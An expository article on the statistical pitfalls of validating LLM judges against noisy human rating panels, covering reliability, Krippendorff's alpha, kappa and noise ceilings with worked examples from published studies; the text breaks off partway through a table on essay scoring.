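# Statistical pitfalls in validating automated graders against noisy human panels

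## How automated graders are checked against human raters

Language models produce a lot of text that has no answer key, such as summaries, advice and replies to open questions. Developers long relied on paid human raters to rate this text. Many now use another language model, called an LLM judge, which receives the text and written criteria and returns a score. A judge is cheap and fast, but its scores mean little until they are tested, so developers compare them with human ratings of the same outputs.

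Suppose a developer wants a judge to score chatbot replies for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The developer draws a sample of replies (the items), has five people (the panel) rate every one, and averages each reply's five ratings into a pooled label. The developer then correlates the judge's scores with the pooled labels and reports the correlation as evidence that the judge works.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) correlated a judge with the mean of three raters and got 0.58 for an image-generation task, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for humorous acronyms. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested 11 candidate judges for *Bloom*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that measures how often a model shows behaviours such as sycophancy. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the judges with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a rank correlation of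 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with 0.75. On 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so the ranking of the judges is less certain than it looks.

Developers use such a number to decide whether the judge can replace a human rater and whether it measures helpfulness. A judge could agree with the five raters as well as another person would and still fail to measure helpfulness, if the judge and the raters all reward long, confident replies. It could also track helpfulness better than any of the five but correlate poorly with their average because the raters were careless. To decide whether the judge can replace a rater, the developer needs to know how well another person would have done in its place. The correlation can't show that the judge measures helpfulness unless the developer has some other reason to think that the human ratings capture it.

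### True scores and rating error

Two careful people may give the same reply a 3 and a 4, and one of them may give it a different score a week later. The standard description of this noise comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. Each rating X is the sum of a true score T, which belongs to the item, and an error E, which belongs to that rater on that occasion:

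X = T + E

The errors average zero, have nothing to do with the true score, and are independent from one rater to the next.

The term "true score" is misleading because its definition doesn't refer to a correct answer. *Reliability of a probabilistic knowledge structure* repeats the definition by the psychometricians Lord and Novick, in which the true score is the expected value of the observed score. For a rated item, that is the average rating it would get if everyone in the population of raters rated it. If a reply gives the wrong dose of a common drug in clear, friendly prose, and lay raters would on average give it 4.6, its true score is 4.6. A pharmacist on the panel who gives it a 1 has then made an "error" of −3.6. With a panel of pharmacists, the true score of the same reply might be close to 1. A mistake that the whole population shares is part of the true score, so averaging more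 ratings doesn't remove it.

Reliability, as *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* sets out, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. For one rater:

r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

This single-rater reliability, r, is also the expected correlation between two raters. Their ratings share only the true score, so the covariance between them is Var(T), and each rater's ratings have variance Var(T) + Var(E). Developers can therefore estimate r from the correlation between raters, without knowing the true scores.

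By this formula, r depends on the items as well as the raters. If a developer adds a batch of gibberish replies to the sample, Var(T) rises and so does r, though nobody rates more carefully. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated the effect with a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank a set of answers. When Zhu's simulation held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, the average coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability figure from one sample of replies may therefore not apply to another.

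### From one rater to a panel

Averaging over several raters leaves the true score where it is and shrinks the error. With k independent raters the error variance falls to Var(E)/k, and putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the panel's mean:

R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Suppose the single-rater reliability in the developer's case is 0.40. If one person's ratings have a variance of 1, 0.40 of that comes from real differences between replies (as the population sees them) and 0.60 is error. Averaging five raters cuts the error variance to 0.12, so the pooled label has a total variance of 0.52. Its reliability is 0.40/0.52, or 0.77, even though the raters correlate with one another at only 0.40. Three raters would give 0.67 and ten 0.87, and it would take fourteen to reach 0.90. The pooled label is much less noisy than any one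 rater's scores, so comparing a judge with it can make the judge look better than it is.

A single-rater reliability of 0.40 is ordinary for work of this kind. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports 0.49 to 0.55 for people rating language models' interpretations of interview material. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports 0.25 for ratings of the accuracy of chatbots' medical answers and 0.52 for ratings of their quality. Averaging three raters raised these to 0.50 and 0.77, as the formula predicts. A large panel can be highly reliable even when its members disagree a great deal. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), trained raters who scored language learners' fluency correlated with one another at only 0.39 on average,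 but the mean of 80 of them had a reliability of 0.98.

### Correlation, raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement

Reports of judge validation use several statistics under the loose name of "agreement", and they can point in opposite directions.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and ignores any constant difference between them. A judge that gives every reply exactly one point more than the panel has a correlation of 1 but never matches the panel's score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges correlated with average human scores at 0.28 and 0.34, and scored too high by 23 and 10 points on average. Subtracting those points from every score would not change either correlation. Such an offset is harmless when a developer uses the scores to rank replies. Bloom, however, reports the share of transcripts that score at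 least 7 out of 10, and an offset changes that share. Gupta and colleagues therefore also checked whether judge and humans put transcripts in the same low, middle or high band, and found the best match at the two ends of the scale.

Raw agreement is the proportion of items on which judge and human give the same label. It is easy to understand, but a judge can score high by always giving the most common label. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) contains an example. A judge deciding whether responses contained faithful descriptions matched the human labels on 102 of 105 responses. It had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones.

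Chance-corrected coefficients remove this credit. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each side kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. For the judge that labelled everything faithful, p_o and p_e are both 102/105, so kappa is zero. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it handles more than two raters and graded scales.

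Two agreement figures are comparable only if they cover the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and reported that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a collection of human choices between two chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance cannot alone explain a drop that large. If each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Much of the gap probably comes from pairs that humans called ties, which the 85% leaves out and kappa apparently includes.

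Ordinal scales also require a choice about how to weight disagreements, since a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily. Its dataset, from the chipmaker Nvidia, resembles the developer's case in that at least three people rated each chatbot reply for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest ratings of each reply. It reached 0.791 after they dropped replies whose ratings still differed widely. Some of this gain may reflect better rating, but some is selection, because keeping the closest ratings raises agreement even if nobody understands the task any better.

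### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics compare one set of ratings with another, which does not establish validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines validity as the extent to which a measurement corresponds to the construct it is supposed to measure. A construct is a quality, such as helpfulness, that nobody can observe directly. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error harms reliability, while systematic error harms validity. Adding raters will fix low reliability, but if the panel is rating the wrong construct, it will only make the measurement of that construct more precise.

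An automated judge can repeat its verdicts consistently and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on every repeat, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95. But when each pair was shown in both orders, they favoured one position in about 69% and 63% of comparisons, respectively. An unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time.

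*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the clearest example of how the choice of human panel affects measured agreement. It uses SummEval, a widely used dataset of 1,600 machine-written news summaries rated by a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. Narayanan scored all the summaries with one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and correlated its scores with each panel's mean ratings. Averaged over four qualities such as coherence and fluency, the correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

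The crowdworkers rated consistently, so they were not clicking at random. Their single-rater reliability was about 0.49, which gives about 0.83 for the average of five raters, higher than for the panel in the running example. The judge was not at fault either, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers were rating something different from what the experts rated. Their scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so the scores were useless for comparing systems, which is what researchers usually want them for. The experts saw one another's scores before their final round and the crowdworkers did not, which may account for part of the difference, and the result does not prove the experts right. But a developer with only the crowd panel would have found it reliable and drawn the wrong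 conclusion about the judge.

Correlating a new measure with an established one is an accepted test, which measurement theorists call convergent validity, but it assumes that the established measure has itself been validated. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that this holds for much of the human evaluation of text, where criteria are often vague or missing. They also found that researchers who validate automated judges on SummEval do not always give the judge the same instructions as the human raters. SummEval's raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 as the quality of individual sentences. One team gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave no definition.

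### How far agreement varies from task to task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) presents JUDGE-BENCH, the broadest early survey of judge–human agreement, which covers 11 models and 20 datasets with existing human annotations. GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, had a kappa of 0.84 when it picked which of two outputs followed an instruction, but −0.24, worse than chance, when it rated the safety of chatbot replies. The appendix partly attributes the safety result to the models' preference for "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe". The human raters also barely agreed with one another on those replies, with an alpha of 0.14. On graded scales, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.82 for mathematical reasoning to 0.17 for one set of Chinese–English translations. Bavaresco and colleagues advised developers to validate a judge on each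 task before using it there, and warned that humans and models may agree because they share a bias.

Those models are now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges. Newer models have improved a great deal where a correct answer exists. Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on JudgeBench, a similarly named but unrelated test of objective correctness. On the human preferences in MT-Bench, the same two models scored 0.45 and 0.49. In software engineering, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) likewise reports no consistent gain from frontier models or teams of models over older judges.

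Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found the same split in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using the same judges, raters and items for every criterion. Three people and five models rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The models' correlation with individual raters was 88% of the raters' correlation with one another on whether an answer met checkable requirements. It was 58% for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucination, two subjective criteria. The raters correlated with one another at 0.47 on the checkable criterion and about 0.36 on the subjective ones. The running example's 0.40 lies between these values.

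Helpfulness was one of four criteria they class as subjective in a separate part of their study, on health advice. There, 14 judges had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. But that dataset merges its annotators' ratings into a single score, so nobody can tell how well one more person would have done.

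## What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Papers that validate judges often report Krippendorff's alpha to show how well their human raters agree. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which several people sort texts such as news articles into categories and the researcher needs to know whether other people would have sorted them the same way. It works even when no rater has rated every item. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

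α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Observed disagreement, D_o, is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement, D_e, is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the sample, regardless of item. If raters always agree, D_o is zero and alpha is 1. If two ratings of the same item differ, on average, as much as two ratings drawn at random from the sample, alpha is 0. If they differ more, alpha is negative.

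### From pairs of ratings to a coefficient

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies as helpful or not. Both say yes to 45 replies, both say no to 45, and they split on 10. Alpha is calculated from pairs of ratings, regardless of who gave which rating. Each reply's pair goes into a "coincidence table" twice, once in each order, so a reply both raters call helpful adds two yes–yes pairs, and a split adds one yes–no pair and one no–yes pair.

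| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The total of 200 is the number of ratings, and each row total of 100 is the number of times the raters used that label. Of the 200 pairs, 20 are mismatches, so D_o is 0.10. D_e is the probability that two ratings drawn at random without replacement differ, which is 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199), or 0.503. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.100/0.503, or 0.80.

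In another sample, helpful replies are rare. Both raters say yes to 2 replies and no to 88, and they again split on 10. Raw agreement is still 90% and D_o still 0.10. But 14 of the 200 ratings are "yes", so D_e is 2 × 14 × 186 / (200 × 199), or 0.131, and alpha is only 0.24.

On a graded scale, alpha weights each mismatch by a squared distance, δ²:

D_o = (1/n) Σ o_ck δ²_ck

D_e = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck

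Here o_ck is the table's entry for ratings c and k, n_c is the number of times raters used c, and n is the total. For nominal labels, which have no order, δ² is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. For interval scales, whose steps are equal, δ² is (c − k)², so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. For ordinal scales, which have an order but no fixed step size, δ² is the square of the number of ratings given from c through k, with each rating at c or k counted as half.

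Krippendorff illustrates this with four raters who scored 12 items from 1 to 5. Among the ratings used to calculate alpha, a score of 1 appears nine times, 2 appears 13 times, 4 appears five times and 5 appears three times. The ordinal distance between 1 and 2 is (4.5 + 6.5)², or 121, and between 4 and 5 it is (2.5 + 1.5)², or 16. The interval distance is 1 in both cases. For these ratings, alpha is 0.74 with nominal distances, 0.82 with ordinal and 0.85 with interval.

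The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people use a four-point scale to judge from 40 newspaper articles how likely a political challenger was to win. Alpha was 0.48 with nominal distances and 0.76 with ordinal ones, because most disagreements were only one point apart. An alpha for a rating scale is hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used.

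To allow for missing ratings, alpha also weights the pairs. An item with m ratings produces m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each enters the table with a weight of 1/(m − 1), so every rating counts once, however many people rated the item. Krippendorff's example has 41 ratings out of a possible 48. One item has a single rating, which forms no pair and drops out, so alpha uses the other 40. The weighting suits developers who give each rater only part of the sample. It does not help if raters skip the replies they find hard, because alpha then mainly measures agreement on the easy ones.

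### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Alpha has several close relatives, which differ mainly in what they mean by chance. Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's own mix of labels, while an older coefficient, Scott's pi, pools the labels of both raters, as alpha does. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels and, despite its name, generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out. If no ratings are missing, nominal alpha follows directly from Fleiss' kappa, K:

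α = 1 − (1 − K)(n − 1)/n

In the sample with few helpful replies, this turns 0.232 into 0.236. With thousands of ratings the difference vanishes.

Unlike alpha, Cohen's kappa can rise when two raters differ more in how often they use a label, even if they disagree on just as many items. In the same sample, if each rater says yes on five of the ten splits, kappa is 0.23. If one rater says yes on all ten, that rater uses "yes" twelve times and the other only twice, yet kappa rises to 0.26. Alpha is 0.24 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason. The difference is usually small, so a developer who has already computed kappa for two raters will rarely learn much by switching to alpha.

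With interval distances, alpha is a form of the intraclass correlation, which compares the variance within items to the total variance. D_o is twice the variance within items and D_e is twice the total variance, so alpha estimates the single-rater reliability r from the previous section. Unlike a Pearson correlation, alpha treats any constant gap between raters as error. If two raters' scores each have a variance of 1 and one rater always scores one point higher, their interval alpha is only 0.60.

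Krippendorff's alpha also does not rise with the size of the panel. In the running example it is about 0.40, while the reliability of the five raters' mean is 0.77. Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the mean, so "alpha" alone could refer to either number.

### Rare labels

Critics call it a paradox that alpha can be 0.80 in one sample and 0.24 in another when the raters agree on 90% of items in both. To see their point, suppose two raters each mislabel 5% of items at random, whatever the correct label is. They will disagree on 9.5% of items in any sample. Their alpha is 0.81 if half the items are truly "yes", 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. The raters are equally careful in all three cases, so a developer who read alpha as a measure of care would blame them for a drop caused by the mix of items.

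Some alternatives avoid this by fixing the level of chance agreement in advance. The coefficient S assumes that raters who guessed would use every category equally often, which gives 0.80 for both of the 100-item samples. Artstein and Poesio reject the argument that this is the best assumption when the distribution of categories isn't known beforehand, because researchers can estimate that distribution from the ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff object that S rises when a scale includes categories that raters rarely or never use. Adding three unused labels to the yes/no question would raise S from 0.80 to 0.88 even if every rating stayed the same.

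Their more basic defence of alpha is that ratings are useful only if they tell items apart. The ratings in the skewed sample barely do this. At least one rater said yes to 12 replies, and both said yes to only 2 of these. If "yes" meant "harmful", the developer would have little idea which replies were harmful. Two people who each said yes to a random 7% of the replies would agree on 87%, so the raters' 90% agreement is a weak result.

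I think both sides are right, but about different questions. A low alpha in a skewed sample shows that the labels poorly distinguish the items in that sample, but not that the raters were careless. Alpha is also imprecise when one label is rare. If the raters had both said yes on two of the ten items they split on, alpha would have risen from 0.24 to 0.46 in the skewed sample, but only from 0.80 to 0.84 in the balanced one.

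Adding more harmful replies to the sample would raise alpha and make it more stable, but the new figure would describe only the enriched sample. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample of the material whose reliability is in question, and in ordinary use harmful replies might still be one in a hundred. Publishing the full table of labels lets readers work out how often the raters agreed on the harmful label.

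### Two panels with low alphas

Both effects, chance agreement and skewed labels, appear in published work on judges, though neither explains as much as the papers suggest.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, analysed 761 MT-Bench comparisons in which at least two people had chosen the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. Human agreement was 0.827 by "accuracy" and 0.478 by ordinal alpha. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the gap to chance agreement, which accuracy does not correct for. But accuracy here means a match with the human raters' majority vote, and 599 of the comparisons had only two raters, who have no majority when they disagree. If one rater's choice is counted as the majority anyway, that rater still scores a match, and an accuracy of 0.827 on these comparisons corresponds to the two raters agreeing only about 65% of the time. About half of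 the gap would then come from how accuracy counts disagreements rather than from chance agreement.

A judge can look closer to human raters by alpha than by accuracy. The best judge in the study, Qwen 3, matched the human vote with an accuracy of 0.719, well below the human raters' 0.827. Its alpha was 0.426, much closer to their 0.478. Accuracy favored the human raters because their own ratings helped decide the vote, while Qwen's did not.

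Skewed labels come up in *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a judge detects manipulation better when it can compare a response with a more honest version. To check their material, the researchers had three annotators per question pick the most and least manipulative of three responses, for 130 questions. A small model wrote one response normally, one under instructions to manipulate the reader subtly, and one under those same instructions while the researchers adjusted its internal activations towards honesty.

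Alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04 for the single choices and 0.20 for the full ranking. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the near-zero values largely to skew, since annotators rated the manipulative response as worse than the normal one 72% of the time. But a skew of that size would not bring alpha near zero if annotators agreed well. It implies chance agreement of 60%, so annotators who agreed 90% of the time would still have had an alpha of 0.75. These annotators agreed 59% of the time, which is no better than chance.

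Still, this result is compatible with the study's main use of the ratings. If every manipulative response was worse than its normal counterpart, then the correct answer was the same for all 130 questions, so there were no differences between questions for alpha to detect. In that case, annotators who were right 72% of the time and made independent errors would have an alpha of about zero. Eshuijs and colleagues accordingly rely on the overall direction of the ratings. They also found a faint signal for individual questions: the human majority matched a language-model judge on 84% of questions, against 77% expected by chance. The ratings support the claim that the manipulative instructions worked on the whole, but not a claim about any particular response.

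### Where 0.80 and 0.667 come from

Many papers call an alpha above 0.80 good and one between 0.667 and 0.80 tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the higher figure to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Researchers in that field typically coded texts by hand for two variables and then tested whether the two were correlated. Krippendorff observed that such correlations tended not to be statistically significant when the coding's reliability was below 0.8. His observation was about that kind of study and assumed that the disagreement was random noise.

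The lower figure marked the range in which researchers might still draw tentative conclusions. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide to software for coding texts, lists 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as alternative minimums for a researcher to choose from, in a table that follows the 2019 edition of Krippendorff's book. Hayes and Krippendorff likewise leave the minimum to the research problem. In their newspaper example alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They conclude that the data would be in serious trouble if the study required 0.80 but would probably be acceptable if it required 0.70. (The interval is probably too narrow, because they resampled pairs of ratings as if pairs from the same article were independent.)

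Neither cut-off transfers easily to validating a judge. A developer who compares the judge with a pooled label needs the average rating to be reliable. The 80 fluency raters from the previous section would fail both cut-offs, yet their average was almost free of noise. A low alpha is a much more serious problem if the developer plans to train on single ratings or act on individual harmful replies.

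### Conditions for reading alpha as reliability

The developer must collect ratings under certain conditions for alpha to be evidence that another panel would produce similar ratings. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires raters to work only from identical written instructions, without discussing the task. They must be "freely replaceable", meaning their qualifications are common enough for a researcher to find similar people elsewhere. The panel should also reflect the range of people who will rely on the data, and two raters may not be enough for that.

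Breaking these conditions usually raises agreement. Krippendorff warns against choosing raters who know one another well, training them in ways nobody writes down, and letting them settle doubtful cases by consensus. The expert ratings in SummEval, the dataset of news summaries from the previous section, show how large the effect can be. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, the experts' agreement in the first round was 0.41 on a chance-corrected scale, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. In the second round, after the experts had seen one another's scores, it was 0.71. They may have corrected real mistakes, but the 0.71 doesn't measure how well three new experts would agree if they worked alone.

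### Adding a judge to the panel

A developer might enter the judge as a sixth rater and report one alpha for all six. The formula allows this, and Krippendorff says alpha can describe agreement among measuring instruments. A judge can also meet some of the conditions, since it can receive the panel's written instructions and rate without seeing anyone else's scores. However, the teams that used SummEval did not always give the judge those instructions.

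An automated judge fails the condition of interchangeability because of the kind of errors it makes. Human raters also have habits, such as scoring severely or favoring long replies, but these partly cancel across a large panel, and a severe rater who leaves will probably be replaced by someone with different habits. A judge that favors whichever answer appears in a certain position, like the two that Norman and colleagues tested, applies that preference to every item it rates. If the developer uses it in place of the whole panel, no other rater offsets the preference.

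Krippendorff distinguishes stability, which is one rater's consistency over time, from replicability, which is agreement between different people who follow the same instructions. Running the same judge several times measures only its stability. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of 0.563 across three runs of Qwen 3, compared with 0.478 among the human raters. This shows only that Qwen's runs agreed with one another more than the human raters did.

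Not all of a judge's errors repeat from run to run. Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the comparisons. A majority vote over runs removes some of that variation but not the judge's stable preferences. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked Qwen whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. Taking the majority of three runs raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) from 79.4% to 80.6%.

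A joint alpha would also hide a poor judge. Five people and one judge form 15 pairs on each item, and only 5 include the judge. Suppose the people correlate with one another at 0.40 and the judge correlates with each of them at only 0.10. If all six have the same average score and spread, the joint alpha is 0.30, the same as it would be if all six correlated with one another at 0.30.

An increase in the joint alpha would also be ambiguous. A judge that gave every reply its true score would correlate with each person at about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40) and raise the joint alpha to 0.48. A judge that had only learned the panel's shared preference for long replies could do the same.

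A developer can avoid this confusion by reporting alpha for the human raters alone and measuring judge–human agreement separately. Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on SummEval, counting only pairs made up of one judge rating and one human rating. The highest agreement between a judge and the experts was 0.726, for factual consistency, compared with 0.798 among the experts themselves. For fluency, agreement between judges and human raters was much lower and sometimes negative.

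### Patterned disagreement and shared bias

Alpha summarizes all disagreement in one number, so two panels can have the same alpha for different reasons, such as careless rating in one and a vague question in the other. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement to use alongside alpha.

Reidsma and Carletta showed by simulation that this distinction has practical consequences. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human error, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. Random errors had largely no effect on what the network learned, and it scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so its score against the rater's labels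 overstated how often it was right. If the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even when agreement was above 0.8. The simulation used Cohen's kappa, but Reidsma and Carletta report much the same results with alpha. A judge tuned on a panel's ratings could learn the panel's rating habits in the same way.

One way to check whether two raters' disagreements have a pattern is to look only at the items on which they disagree and test whether one rater's labels predict the other's. If the labels aren't predictive, a pattern may still exist, since there are often too few disagreements to reveal it.

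Krippendorff's alpha can't detect a bias that all the raters share, because it makes them agree. If five lay raters all give 5 out of 5 to a friendly reply that gives the wrong drug dose, alpha counts their ratings as perfect agreement on that item. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

SummEval's crowdworkers may have agreed with one another but not with the experts because they gave each summary a general mark and repeated it for all four qualities. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures, the crowdworkers' alpha with one another was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every quality, and the spread of their scores hardly changed from one quality to the next. Their alpha with the experts was never above 0.25.

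The developer needs to compare the panel's ratings with something outside the panel to find such a problem. Krippendorff calls agreement with a trusted standard "accuracy" and ranks it above replicability as evidence, but notes that such standards rarely exist for the material people have to rate. A pharmacist can supply a standard for a drug dose, but for the helpfulness of a reply to an open question, the developer usually has only more people's opinions.

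## How averaging the human ratings can inflate a judge's apparent performance

In the running example, two people's ratings of the same replies correlate at 0.40. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.55 with the average of the five raters, a developer might wrongly conclude that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with one another. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the human ratings, but the 0.40 comes from comparing individual ratings, which keep all of their noise. A judge exactly as noisy as one person would also correlate with the average at 0.55. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* points out that the same mismatch affects the validation of judges in software engineering.

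### Three reference values

The expected correlations follow from the model X = T + E. Let the judge's score be J = T + E_J, where E_J has the same variance as one person's error and is independent of the panel's errors. The pooled label is Y = T + Ē, where Ē has variance Var(E)/k. The judge and the panel share only the true score, so their covariance is Var(T), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

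corr(J, Y) = Var(T) / √[(Var(T) + Var(E)) (Var(T) + Var(E)/k)] = √(r R_k)

A judge that knew every true score would have no error of its own. Its correlation with the pooled label would be

corr(T, Y) = Var(T) / √[Var(T) (Var(T) + Var(E)/k)] = √R_k

This second value is the noise ceiling. In the running example, one person's ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.40 comes from true scores, and the five-person average has a variance of 0.52. Two people's ratings therefore correlate at 0.40. A judge as noisy as one person correlates with the average at 0.40/√0.52, or 0.55, and a perfect judge correlates with it at √(0.40/0.52), or 0.88.

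A judge whose correlation with the five-person average only matches the human–human correlation of 0.40 is noisier than a single rater. Its error variance would be about 1.5, two and a half times that of one rater. A judge that is less noisy than a person can legitimately exceed 0.55, the correlation expected between one additional rater and the average. The upper limit is 0.88, the correlation expected for a judge with no error, assuming that the judge does not share the panel's errors.

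### Panel size and noise

Each cell below gives the expected correlation for a judge as noisy as one person, followed by the noise ceiling.

| Correlation between two people | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.88 | 0.59 / 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.99 |

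A developer who hires five more raters will see the judge's correlation rise from 0.55 to 0.59, though the judge has not changed. As the panel grows very large, the judge's correlation approaches √r, where r is the correlation between two human raters, so its spurious lead over human–human agreement approaches √r − r. That lead is at most 0.25, which occurs when r is 0.25.

Noisier human ratings lower a judge's correlation with the panel average, but they make that correlation look better relative to the one between individual raters. With five raters who correlate with each other at 0.80, a judge as noisy as one person correlates with the panel average at 0.87, which is 9% higher. If the raters correlate at only 0.20, the judge's correlation drops to 0.33, but this is 67% higher than theirs.

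Both effects appear in a field test by Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*. Their system captions a street photograph and uses the caption to classify how safe the street would feel to a pedestrian. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs, and the system's classes correlated with the average ratings at only 0.262, which they call a weak relationship. But the raters disagreed so much that a single rating had an estimated reliability of 0.138, and the average rating 0.525. By the formula above, one more person's ratings would be expected to correlate with the average at √(0.138 × 0.525), or 0.27, so the system predicted the average about as poorly as one resident would. Individual ratings lead to the same conclusion, since the system correlated with them at 0.125, close to the 0.138 expected between two people.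 Comparing the system's correlation with the average (0.262) to the correlation expected between two people (0.138) would have made the system look nearly twice as good as a person.

Researchers can also underrate a judge. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated answers about European Court of Human Rights cases, and three judges correlated with their average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a pattern shared among models rather than human judgment. But the human raters' alpha was 0.09 on one criterion, comprehensiveness. If that figure held for the scores in the comparison, the noise ceiling would be about 0.48, and a fourth person would be expected to correlate with the average at only 0.14. The conclusion may still be right, since the judges agreed with one another far more (0.41) than the people did, but a low correlation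 with such a noisy average is weak evidence for it.

### Essay scoring

Researchers in automated essay scoring have long treated agreement between two human raters as a model's target. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the three reference values for this field and shows that human–human agreement is the lowest of them. The field usually measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size and is close to the correlation when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread.

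Uto first tested the derivation on simulated essays, whose true scores are known. Each run had 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10. Two simulated raters scored each essay with random error, and the target was the rounded average of their scores. The table shows the mean weighted kappas over 100 runs at each noise level.

| Standard deviation of rating error | Two raters | Judge as noisy as one rater (estimate) | Noise ceiling (estimate) | Perfect judge (measured) |
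|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 0.50 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 2.00 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| 3.00 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

The ceiling estimated from the two raters' scores was never more than about 0.01 above what a perfect judge scored. At the highest noise level, the perfect judge scored 0.80 while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.48, so using human agreement as the ceiling would have set it far too low.

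Uto then calculated the same values for two real collections of essays, each with two ratings per essay. ASAP has essays on eight prompts, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. Uto used two scoring models for each collection. One was BERT, an early language model that Uto trained on that collection, and the other was a stronger published model.

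| Average weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Judge as noisy as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
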